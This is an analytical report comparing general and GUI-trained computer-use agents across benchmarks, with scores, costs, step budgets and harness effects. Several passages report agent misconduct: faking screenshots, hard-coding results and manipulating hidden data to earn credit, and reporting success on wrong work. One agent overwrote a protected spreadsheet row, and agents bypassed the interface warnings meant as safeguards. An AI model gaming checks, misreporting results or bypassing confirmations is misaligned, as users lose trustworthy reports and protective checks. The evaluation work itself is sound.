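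Claude Fable 5's 5.6-point lead over Holo3 in August is about 20 tasks. Holo3's score is the average of two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If Fable 5's score varies as much from run to run, its lead is about twice the standard error of the difference. A real difference is therefore likely, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation well, and Fable 5 has only one.

Developers' own figures are even closer. The highest score Steel.dev lists is 86.1%, for Alibaba's general model Qwen3.8 Max in August 2026. In the same month Yutori, which sells computer-use models and also tracks the leaderboards, reported 85.3% for its Navigator n2, a difference of about three tasks. But n2, a GUI-trained model with 27 billion parameters, can also type shell commands and write code. It may owe some of its score to the command line, so the result should not be compared directly with screen-only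 runs. Yutori's list of all verified results includes an agentic framework that scored 90.2%, also with code. At this level, too few tasks remain unsolved to separate the best models.

### Workflows of an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, leaves agents much more room to improve. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It must read the guidelines, find the right amount among messy receipts, match the purchases against emails and bank records, and find the user's employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the records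 only by asking the user, who is played by a language model.

To make such tasks repeatable, the developers built 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, which they can reset before every run. Scripts check most of the result, and a language model grades the rest, which accounts for about 11.5% of the total score.

All seven models in the launch results of *OSWorld 2.0* are general, so the results can't show a gap between general models and computer-use agents. They do show that scores on short tasks are a poor guide to scores on long ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7 Plus all score between 72% and 76% on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0, Sonnet 4.6 has a partial score of 41.5% and the other three have about 22%. GUI-trained models that do well on two-minute tasks could also do much worse on long ones. Neither Steel.dev nor Yutori lists an OSWorld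 2.0 score for Holo3, so it is unknown whether its skill carries over to longer tasks.

Binary completion and partial score also differ widely for the same run. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. A completed task counts in full toward the partial score, so an agent with binary completion B and partial score P averaged (P − B) / (1 − B) on the tasks it failed to complete. That average is 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5, so the two models differ almost entirely in how many tasks they completed.

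Binary completion is more useful to someone who needs a whole task done, such as filing a claim, but it is noisy because one task changes the score by almost a percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of the tasks at medium reasoning effort and 8.3% at maximum effort, a difference of one task, while its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts binary completion. Steel.dev and Yutori rank by partial score, and developers usually advertise it, so the headline figures since launch look much higher than 20.6%.

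The next table keeps the two apart. "Offline subset" refers to the tasks that work without internet access, in the benchmark's August 2026 version.

| System | Kind | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 77.9% | 41.7% | Developer's run, modified tasks and grading; Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 72.6% | Not given | Developer's run, offline subset; OpenAI |
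| Claude Opus 5 | General | 70.6% | Not given | Developer's average of five runs; Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 69.2% | Not given | Developer's best of three runs, offline subset; Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI; Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | General | 66.9% | 32.0% | Developer's run; Steel.dev |
| Navigator n2 | GUI-trained | 65.2% | Not given | Developer's run, batched actions; Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) |
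| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 62.7% | 27.3% | Run by Snorkel AI; Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab's run, batched actions; *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 49.5% | 13.0% | XLANG Lab's run, batched actions; *OSWorld 2.0* |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score as of late November 2026, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Its partial score is 11.8 points higher than the 66.1% of the previous version, Fable 5, and it is unclear how much of that rise comes from the changes. Among the runs that Steel.dev considers comparable, Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest binary completion, at 32.0%, so even the strongest agents leave about two thirds of the workflows unfinished under the ordinary rules. Steel.dev's list does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November.

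It is unclear whether the offline subset is easier than the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the subset in OpenAI's run and about 63% on the full set, while Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the subset, slightly below the 70.6% Anthropic reported for the full set. Under matching conditions, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points. Its lead over n2 is less clear because n2 has no published score on the subset alone.

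Navigator n2 is the only GUI-trained model in the table. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) calls it "general-purpose", meaning that it can operate a whole desktop, whereas Yutori's earlier models could only browse. By OSWorld's definition, it would count as specialized because Yutori trained it to operate computers. At its launch on 26 August, it scored 5.4 points below Opus 5, the best general model in Yutori's comparison, and 2.6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap to Opus 5 is about as large as Holo3's gap to Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified. GUI training can evidently help with tasks that last more than an hour as well as with two-minute ones.

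Yutori has published only partial scores for n2, not the share of tasks it completes. Models with similar partial scores complete 27 to 32% of the tasks, and n2 may well do the same. But the two measures are only loosely related. Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0%, 6 points higher than Muse Spark 1.3, but completes 28.25% of the tasks, almost 4 points fewer.

When XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by the difficulties they contain, agents did worst where they had to infer unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting records, or notice changes during the task. These remaining weaknesses don't look like gaps in knowledge of interfaces. A developer could still train for these skills in simulated software, and Yutori trains n2 on long workflows, but such training would teach agents to keep records straight more than to find the right button.

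### How Yutori trained n2

Yutori has agents explore a program to find out what users can do in it, then turns the findings into tasks. It writes a verifier for every task, which is a test that inspects the final state of the software. More agents then attempt the tasks, partly to expose verifiers that accept wrong results or reject right ones. Yutori produced more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications this way in two months. The model learns from example trajectories through supervised fine-tuning and then practises through reinforcement learning, with the verifiers supplying the reward. Once the model reliably solves a task, Yutori moves that task to the fine-tuning set and gives the model harder ones.

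The training also covers the choice between clicking and typing commands. To rename 100 photos, for example, n2 can write one short loop instead of renaming each file by hand. Its score is therefore evidence that practice at using computers in general helps, but it doesn't show how much the practice at using the screen contributed.

The timing of the releases may also have somewhat inflated n2's lead over Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came out before anyone could learn from the OSWorld 2.0 results. Yutori launched n2 exactly two months after the benchmark's release, and it cites the benchmark's analysis of agents that switch badly between interfaces as a reason for training n2 to switch well. That is a sensible use of a benchmark, and nothing suggests that Yutori trained on the test tasks.

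Yutori's comparisons on other benchmarks need similar care. On MyPCBench, Yutori lists 82.6% for n2 and 45.1% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% with three tries per task in Hu and colleagues' test. The extra tries seem unlikely to explain all of the 40-point difference, and the harness probably matters too.

### Size and cost

The case for small GUI-trained models is strongest when price matters. Yutori reports that n2 costs $1.46 per OSWorld 2.0 task. In XLANG Lab's runs, GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task, and Opus 4.8, with batched actions and maximum reasoning effort, cost about $72.40. n2 had a higher partial score than either model, at roughly a seventeenth of the cost of GPT-5.5 and a fiftieth of the cost of Opus 4.8.

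MiniMax M3, the cheapest general model in XLANG Lab's test, cost about $2.40 per task, more than n2, and its partial score was 22.3%, about a third of n2's. MiniMax M3 took one action per turn, while n2 could take several, but this batching is unlikely to explain the 43-point difference, because it added only 5.5 points to Opus 4.8's score and none to Opus 4.7's.

Cost per completed task is a stricter measure, since a half-finished visa application is of little use. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $350 for Opus 4.8, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. For n2, the figure would be about $6 if it completed a quarter of the tasks, and it would still be lower than MiniMax M3's if n2 completed only 3%. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. When an agent fails on most tasks, a person has to check every result, and an hour of that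 person's time costs more than many runs of n2, so a model that costs more per attempt but completes more tasks can be cheaper overall.

General models have been getting cheaper too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from the previous version. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50. Yutori charges $0.50 and $4 for n2, so Fable 5.2 would cost 10 to 16 times as much for the same number of tokens, before discounts for repeated input. According to Yutori, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of general models, had a partial score of 59.0% in early September, only about 6 points below n2.

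Comparing the models by size leads to the same conclusion as comparing them by price. Qwen3.8 Max scored less than a point higher than n2 on OSWorld-Verified, and a related public version of it has 2.4 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as n2. GUI training seems to be a good substitute for size on this kind of work, though the large models may have had such training too. A developer can give a large model the same training and also sell it for many other uses, and the buyer then pays for abilities that a computer-use task may never need.

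A small model may need more steps to reach a high score. With a budget of 150 steps, n2 had a partial score of 45.5%, just below GPT-5.5 at 46.7%. With 300 steps, n2 rose to 62.0%, while GPT-5.5 rose only to 49.5% and stayed there. More steps also mean a longer wait for the user. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a median of about 96 for a person.

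### What the benchmarks cover

OSWorld scores support a fairly modest claim about computer use. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark concludes that a model with a near-perfect score can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux-based environments. Most office workers use Windows or a Mac, and OSWorld has only 43 extra Windows tasks, which don't count towards the score. The tasks draw partly on public forums and tutorials, and Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination (that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data) as medium. Contamination could raise the scores of both general and GUI-trained models, but the narrow range of programs is a particular concern with GUI-trained ones. Training a model on thousands of practice tasks in LibreOffice and GIMP may improve its OSWorld score more than its performance on unfamiliar software. Yutori's n2 scored 83.1% on MacAgentBench,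 which covers 25 Mac applications. This is some evidence of wider skill, although Yutori also designed n2 for the Mac.

OSWorld 2.0 covers a wider range of tasks, from video editing and music notation to insurance claims, but its workflows are based less on professional practice than their length suggests. About 90% come from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software. Only a few came from interviews with practitioners, which produced good tasks but cost too much to repeat on a large scale. Some of the most realistic difficulties are also rare, with only six tasks requiring the agent to ask the user something and only ten changing while it works.

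Computer Agent Arena uses tasks written by its users rather than a fixed set. Each user chooses a virtual machine, often with programs or files already open, and types an instruction. Two anonymous agents attempt the task at the same time on identical machines, and the user picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns these votes into ratings. If two agents have ratings a and b, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so a rating advantage of 0.7 means winning about two comparisons in three.

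The arena is a useful check on the other benchmarks because developers can't easily train for tasks that users make up on the spot. But its ratings only compare agents with each other. An agent can win by failing less badly than its opponent, and a wide gap in ratings doesn't show how many tasks either agent finished. Users also judge largely by what they see, so an agent that changes the wrong address and reports success may well win a vote, even though a checking script would fail it.

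## The same model under different test conditions

Changing the test setup can shift a model's score by more than the gap between general and GUI-trained models. On the dates compared above, that gap ranged from 0.3 to 18.2 points on OSWorld-Verified. A larger step budget raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same benchmark by 20 points, and changing the harness shifted Claude Opus 4.7's score on another set of tasks by 28 points. Access to a command line can have just as large an effect, which makes it unclear whether a general model needs much GUI skill.

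### Step budgets

Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results includes several models that XLANG Lab's leaderboard lists at three step budgets.

| Model | Kind | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Gain from 15 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 20.0 |
| o3 | General | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 13.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 10.2 |
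| OpenCUA-72B | GUI-trained | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 6.0 |
| computer-use-preview | GUI-trained | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | 4.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-trained | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 2.9 |

Sonnet 4.5 leads OpenCUA-72B by 3.9 points with 15 steps and by 17.9 points with 100, so raising the step limit more than quadruples the gap. The step limit can also change which model scores higher. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small GUI-trained model that can also write code, scored 46.9% with 15 steps, 4.0 points above Sonnet 4.5, but 48.0% with 50 steps, 10.1 points below it.

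The GUI-trained models of 2025 may have gained little from extra steps because their training taught them short routes, so they had usually finished by step 15. Or they may have been too weak to make use of more steps. Weak general models also gained little (Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 4.4% to 5.0%), which favors the second explanation. The much newer Navigator n2 gained 19.7 points on OSWorld 2.0 between 150 and 500 steps, which also favors it.

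On those longer tasks, the effect of the step limit depends partly on batching, which lets a model take several actions per step. In the partial scores that Yutori lists, Claude Opus 4.7 trailed GPT-5.5 by 26.4 points with 150 steps but by only 0.4 with 500. GPT-5.5 could batch actions in those runs, while Opus took one per step, so GPT-5.5 could do more in 150 steps. In *OSWorld 2.0*, batching raised Opus 4.7's binary completion at 500 steps from 13.9% to 18.2%, a gain of about five tasks.

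### Harness, prompt and grading

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, it fixed a bug in its harness's zoom tool that arose when the model batched its actions, and it raised the harness's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then reran its older models and concluded that it had been "underreporting" their scores. Vellum reports that the corrected score for Opus 4.7 is 82.8%, up from 78.0%.

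That correction of 4.8 points is nearly as large as Claude Fable 5's 5.6-point lead over the GUI-trained Holo3. Opus 4.8's 83.4% is 5.4 points above its predecessor's old score but only 0.6 above the corrected one. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes. XLANG Lab kept a limit of 16,000 tokens per turn in its OSWorld 2.0 runs. With batching, Opus 4.8 averaged only about 2,200 tokens per turn in those runs, so the limit can have affected only unusually long turns.

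Even after the fixes, different testers get different scores from the same model. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, lists Opus 4.8 at 77.3% on OSWorld-Verified with an ordinary screen-based harness, 6.1 points below Anthropic's figure. Harness differences of this size could explain why Alibaba's two reports give different WebArena scores for the same model.

The effects are much larger when a model runs in software that another company designed for its own models. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 114 tasks that require both the screen and the command line, and added the same screenshot, mouse and keyboard tools to four existing agent programs. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 35.1% in the open-source OpenClaw and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex CLI, 33.3% in OpenClaw and 14.9% in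 Claude Code. Opus therefore led by 26 points in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 led by 22 in Codex CLI. The RiskWebWorld results suggest that GUI-trained models are at least as sensitive to an unfamiliar agent program.

Prompts can have similar effects on tests of a single click. General Agents, a start-up with its own computer-use models, reported 20% for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model on Showdown Clicks, a set of about 500 screenshots with one target each. Its own models scored roughly 70% and 80%. An independent developer then got 50% from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, mainly by changing the prompt. The original prompt offered scrolling, typing, dragging and other actions, while the new one allowed only a click and asked for the coordinates in a format the model already tended to use. This made the test somewhat easier, because the model no longer had to choose an action. Still,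 the much smaller model scored 30 points higher, which suggests that the published 20% was largely due to a mismatch between model and prompt. On OSWorld-G, another clicking test, the developer got 43% from the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with a published 27%.

Grading can change scores as much as prompting does. Li and colleagues use a model to judge each run by inspecting its files, screenshots and record. An agent that fakes a screenshot or hard-codes a result gets no credit. GPT-5.5's pass rate in OpenClaw is 33.3% under this judge and 53.5% when only the outcome counts.

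### Frameworks around a fixed model

Adding the grounding model Jedi-7B more than doubled o3's score in 2025, but frameworks seem to add less to newer models. In May 2026, Pointer's framework scored 83.6% on OSWorld-Verified with Opus 4.7. That is 5.6 points above the model's original score, but only 0.8 points, or about three tasks, above its corrected score. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the framework scored 81.5%, compared with 72.1% for the model alone. This gain looks larger, but the 72.1% dates from March, before Anthropic announced its corrections, and may be too low. Pointer's agent could also write code, which the models alone could not do in the official screen-only runs.

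Frameworks differ from each other about as much as they differ from bare models. Four frameworks ran Claude Opus 4.5 with 100 steps and one attempt per task, and scored between 66.0% (Simular's Agent S3) and 76.3% (VLAA-GUI). Agent S3 reached 72.6% by using ten attempts per task. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that this made it the first system to pass the human baseline. The margin was less than one task. Few users can give an agent ten attempts, since an agent that has sent the wrong email cannot start again from a clean copy of the machine.

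The highest scores are the hardest to interpret. Intelligence Indeed's framework leads OSWorld-Verified at 90.2%, but the leaderboard doesn't name the model inside it, so nobody can subtract that model's own score to see what the framework adds. The same problem affects Simular's newer agent, Sai, which reached its 73% on OSWorld 2.0 at about two thirds of the cost of Opus 5, according to Cross. The 73% is a partial score, although Cross reads it as the share of tasks that Sai could handle without human help.

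StateAct gives a better estimate of what a framework adds on long tasks, because Yang and colleagues keep the model fixed and remove parts of the system one at a time. The main agent, Opus 4.8, uses a shell, Python and a file editor. It delegates web pages to a browser subagent, and it delegates anything that requires the screen to a GUI subagent that takes screenshots and clicks. When the main agent tries to stop, a separate checker inspects the saved result without seeing the agent's account of what it did.

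On OSWorld 2.0, StateAct raised Opus 4.8's binary completion rate from 20.6% to 26.9%, a gain of about seven tasks, and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The 6.8-point gain in partial score is larger than the 5.4 points by which n2 trailed Opus 5 at its launch. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct added only 1.1 points.

Most of the improvement seems to come from working in code. When the team gave the main agent direct control of the screen and blocked the GUI subagent, the partial score dropped to 51.3%. Without the checker, the score was 57.5%. The checker detects missing or unsaved files well but wrong numbers poorly, and it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Yang and colleagues attribute 38 of the 79 imperfect runs to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. More GUI practice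 would not obviously prevent these errors.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Screen agents and command-line agents usually face different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with identical starting states and checking programs. They rewrote the instructions to describe the desired result without mentioning menus or commands. Screen agents saw screenshots and were allowed to use only the mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents had to make their changes through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands, or "skills", for each application. They were allowed to look at files freely but not to write a script to edit one. The prompts set these rules, but no technical barrier enforced them.

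GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent, with 59.1% of tasks fully correct, and GPT-5.5 in Codex was the best command-line agent, with 48.2%. Comparing these two scores understates the effect of the interface, because the command-line agent also had the newer model. Three models were tested both ways, and each lost about half of its successes or more without the screen: GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% to 24.3%, Opus 4.7 from 55.9% to 24.3%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 49.1% to 25.2%. The GUI-trained EvoCUA-32B scored 23.9% with the screen, so GPT-5.4's drop without the screen was about as large as its 35-point lead over EvoCUA.

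Missing commands explain most of that loss. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checking programs tested. For example, one task asks for four chapter labels in the audio editor Audacity. Screen agents used the menus, but the available commands could not reliably create the labels. When Zhou and colleagues had Codex repair the skills with access to the checking programs, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound because the repairs targeted the conditions used to grade the agent. Even after the repairs, success on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 through the screen, and success on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%.

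Zhou and colleagues also checked whether screen agents fail because they don't know the procedure. For 176 tasks, they told GPT-5.4 which menus to open and in what order to act. Its runs became about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. Since telling GPT-5.4 the procedure helped so little, any benefit from interaction data on such tasks would probably come from making the model better at carrying out the procedure.

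*OpenComputer* (2026), the source of Zhou and colleagues' first tasks, tested Claude Code on 343 tasks suited to the command line. Claude Code can write its own scripts, so it had fewer restrictions than the agents in the matched study. It averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 using the screen, but it passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 (75.2%) or Sonnet 4.6 (73.0%) did with screen control.

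*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a May 2026 test on OSWorld-Verified. The coding agents ran inside the benchmark's virtual machines and received the task text, but no special method for controlling the GUI. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%, while the same models scored 78.7% and 78.0% when working through the screen. An audit raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. The screen scores were not audited and might also have risen, so the remaining gaps of about 7 and 9.5 points probably understate the difference. Even so, coding agents can evidently complete most of the tasks in a benchmark that XLANG Lab designed to test GUI control.

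### Can code replace GUI skill?

If general models can do most computer work in code, they may need little GUI skill and therefore little GUI training. Code is also more precise. Yang and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet cell looks the same on screen whether it contains a formula or a fixed number. A short script can read the difference and change the cell without having to click on it. Li and colleagues report that on OSWorld, a command-line agent that never saw the screen matched the accuracy of a vision agent using the same model, in half the steps. In StateAct, Opus 4.8 called the GUI subagent in only 1.1% of its steps, and never called it on 80 of the 108 tasks.

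*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favor command-line use, such as filtering or adding up many items. Every command-line agent beat every GUI agent. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 68.9%, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a GUI-trained model, scored 33.3%.

Code can help even on tasks that seem to depend on the screen. Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve displays that keep changing, such as a pop-up that moves before the agent's click arrives. GPT-5.5, which works mostly in code, had a partial score of 57.8% on them, against 4.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Six tasks is a small sample, though, and *OSWorld 2.0* warns that an agent can earn credit by manipulating hidden data without responding to the changing display.

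The main objection is that some information exists only on the screen. One WeaveBench task asks the agent to play a desktop game, find where a character or the physics behaves incorrectly, and fix the source code. With commands alone, no model passed more than 3.5% of WeaveBench, compared with up to 35.1% when models had both interfaces in the same harness. With the screen alone, no model passed more than 1.8%, partly because the screenshots overflowed the model's memory. But Li and colleagues included only tasks that require both interfaces, so these results don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

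Li and colleagues' results don't support their further argument that the screen is what holds agents back. They base it on the claim that every capable model has its lowest pass rates in spatial work and design, the two most GUI-heavy fields. But design is GPT-5.5's best field, with a 40.0% pass rate, and Opus 4.7 does worst in data analysis.

StateAct offers better evidence that GUI skill still matters. Yang and colleagues replaced the GUI subagent's model, Opus 4.8, with SFR-CUA, Salesforce's own 31-billion-parameter computer-use model. The partial score barely changed on OSWorld-Verified, from 81.9% to 81.1%, but it fell from 61.6% to 43.2% on OSWorld 2.0, well below what Opus 4.8 achieves through the screen alone. The drop is too large to come only from the 28 tasks on which StateAct originally used the GUI, because those tasks would have had to lose an average of 71 points each. The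 weaker subagent must have lowered scores on other tasks too, perhaps because the main agent called it more often.

A small amount of GUI work can therefore decide the outcome of a long task. In this experiment, however, the general model was better at operating the GUI. Working alone on OSWorld 2.0, SFR-CUA had a partial score of 7.6%, compared with 54.8% for Opus 4.8. The result is evidence that GUI skill matters, but not that it requires a specialized model, and it does not show how Opus 4.8 acquired the skill.

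To show that code is not enough, Yang and colleagues also cite the partial score of 45.9% from a version of their agent that had only a shell. But that version lacked the checker and the subagents as well as the screen, which weakens the comparison.

Working in code has risks that a success rate may not show. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 directly edited the file behind a purchase-order spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7, which stayed closer to the visible program, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval message. Across 216 runs, these two models bypassed the user interface in about a third of tasks. Software often shows warnings and confirmations in that interface, so an agent that bypasses it may also bypass those safeguards.

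### Choosing between the screen and the command line

An agent with both interfaces could in principle use each where it works best, but current models don't always do so. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team tested two of its models on *MyPCBench* (2026), in which a Gemini model is the only judge. The team added a Bash tool, which runs typed commands, to the models' mouse and keyboard control. With the tool, Qwen-CUA's attempts shortened from 63.6 turns to 49.1, but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. The general model Qwen3.7's attempts shortened from 69.3 turns to 53.4, and its score fell from 51.6% to 41.8%.

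The Qwen Team attributes the lower scores to the models not having learned when to switch, so that they sometimes leave the GUI when they should have stayed in it. *OSWorld 2.0* shows a similar pattern. MiniMax M3, which switched back and forth most between code and the GUI, scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5, but MiniMax M3 is also the weaker model. With 184 tasks, chance could easily account for Qwen-CUA's loss of 3.6 points, but less easily for Qwen3.7's loss of 9.8. Qwen-CUA's lead over Qwen3.7 grew from 7.1 points to 13.3, so training on the GUI alone does not seem to have made it worse than the general model at handling an extra tool.

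If switching between commands and GUI actions is a learned skill, training on good examples should help. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small general model Qwen3.5-9B on 4,923 successful runs that combined the two. On OSWorld, the trained model scored 16.8 points higher and took 57% fewer steps with both interfaces than with the GUI alone. Eight of the 16 applications in the training data come from OSWorld, so familiarity with those programs may have contributed. On OSWorld-MCP, where the model had to call tools through an interface absent from its training, it scored 7.8 points higher than the original Qwen3.5-9B.

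## Tests of single skills: finding, knowing and predicting what is on the screen

In early 2025, some general models could plan a computer task well but often clicked in the wrong place. The leading models have largely overcome that weakness, but they still have trouble working out what state a program is in and what has just changed on the screen. GUI-trained models do worse on the few tests of these skills that include them.

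### Finding the target

The 2025 MMBench-GUI results suggested that general models planned well but located targets poorly. Two other benchmarks test only the ability to locate targets, called grounding. In both, the model receives one screenshot and one instruction, and its answer is correct if the point it gives falls inside a box marking the target.

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 such items from 23 professional desktop programs. Its screenshots have such high resolution that a toolbar icon takes up a tiny part of the image. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, object that people rarely work at such resolutions. Their benchmark, OSWorld-G, has 564 items on ordinary-sized screenshots from agents' runs on OSWorld. Some need great precision, such as placing the cursor between a word and the number after it. In another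 54, the instruction refers to something that isn't on the screen, and the right response is to refuse.

The 2025 scores below come from Xie and colleagues. The 2026 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, and the other 2026 scores come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. The 2026 scores on OSWorld-G are for a reworded, easier version.

| Model | Kind | Year | ScreenSpot-Pro | With zoom | OSWorld-G |
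|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (3.5 generation) | General | 2025 | 17.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 2025 | 27.6% | – | 31.4% |
| Operator | GUI-trained | 2025 | 36.6% | – | 40.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B | GUI-trained | 2025 | 38.1% | – | 57.1% |
| Jedi-7B | GUI-trained | 2025 | 39.5% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | General | 2025 | 47.6% | – | 46.5% |
| Seed1.5-VL | General | 2025 | – | – | 62.9% |
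| Seed 2.1 Pro | General | 2026 | 65.3% | 80.7% | 78.0% (reworded) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 2026 | 68.9% | 79.0% | 78.2% (reworded) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | GUI-trained | 2026 | 72.9% | 80.3% | 69.7% (reworded) |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | GUI-trained | 2026 | 76.6% | 81.5% | 78.5% (reworded) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2026 | 76.9% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 2026 | 87.3% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 2026 | 92.7% | – | – |

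Even in 2025, a general model had the best score on each benchmark. Claude missed five out of six targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat every GUI-trained model in the comparison. Only some general models were therefore poor at clicking, and something in the training of the others had evidently fixed the problem.

The 2025 diagnosis no longer fits several general models. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 11 points ahead of Qwen-UI-Agent on ScreenSpot-Pro, and GPT-6 Astra was 16 points ahead. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning effort, which may raise its scores slightly, but the setup would need to have a very large effect to reverse a gap of that size. On MMBench-GUI's own grounding tasks, Qwen 3.7 Plus scores 90.5% and Seed 2.1 Pro 90.9%, against 92.6% for Qwen-UI-Agent.

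Seed 2.1 Pro trails Qwen-UI-Agent by 11.3 points when the models have to find the target in the full screenshot, but by only 0.8 when both can enlarge part of it (the zoom column). GUI training seems to have helped Qwen-UI-Agent find small targets without zooming, which saves a step but adds little accuracy when the model can zoom.

Developers often leave out such details. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, by the makers of the GUI-trained model MAI-UI, complains that the major laboratories rarely report the image resolution, coordinate system or prompt they used, or whether the model could zoom.

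### The Jedi experiment

Xie and colleagues also tested how much a general model would improve if only its clicking got better. They first built Jedi, a training set of 4 million examples, hardly any of which required anyone to operate software.

They collected icons from code repositories and websites, and extracted more from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu applications. For larger elements such as sliders and menus, they took sample code from standard interface libraries and had language models write variations, such as a slider that controls an air conditioner. They rendered the code to make screenshots and took the exact position of every element from the code. They also took whole-screen layouts, with the designers' labels, from templates on the design platform Figma. GPT-4o and Claude then described what the elements looked like and what they did. In some of the finished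 examples, the model has to find an element from an instruction, and in others it has to describe an element marked by a box.

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on this material took about 30 hours on 64 graphics processors. The result, Jedi-7B, scored 54.1% on OSWorld-G, up from 31.4% for the original. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 27.3% to 50.9%, but a better prompt raised its score to 43% without fine-tuning. If the two tests are comparable, about two thirds of the smaller model's gain could have come from learning the answer format.

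Xie and colleagues then paired Jedi with GPT-4o. At each step, GPT-4o looked at the screen and wrote a short instruction, such as to press a certain button, and Jedi turned the instruction into an action with coordinates. They added no other workflow and averaged the results over four runs. On OSWorld, GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the tasks. With Jedi-7B, it completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, the rate rose from 9.4% to 33.7%.

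In the results that Yutori lists for o3, a stronger planner, Jedi raised the score from 23.0% to 51.0%. Taken together, the four scores allow a rough comparison of the two skills. Adding Jedi was worth 22 points to GPT-4o and 28 to o3. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 was worth 18 points without Jedi and 24 with it. So the planner mattered almost as much as the grounding, and each improvement was worth more when the other was already in place, as one would expect if a task needs both. (The GPT-4o runs used the original OSWorld and the o3 runs the corrected release, so the differences between planners are less certain than the gains from Jedi.)

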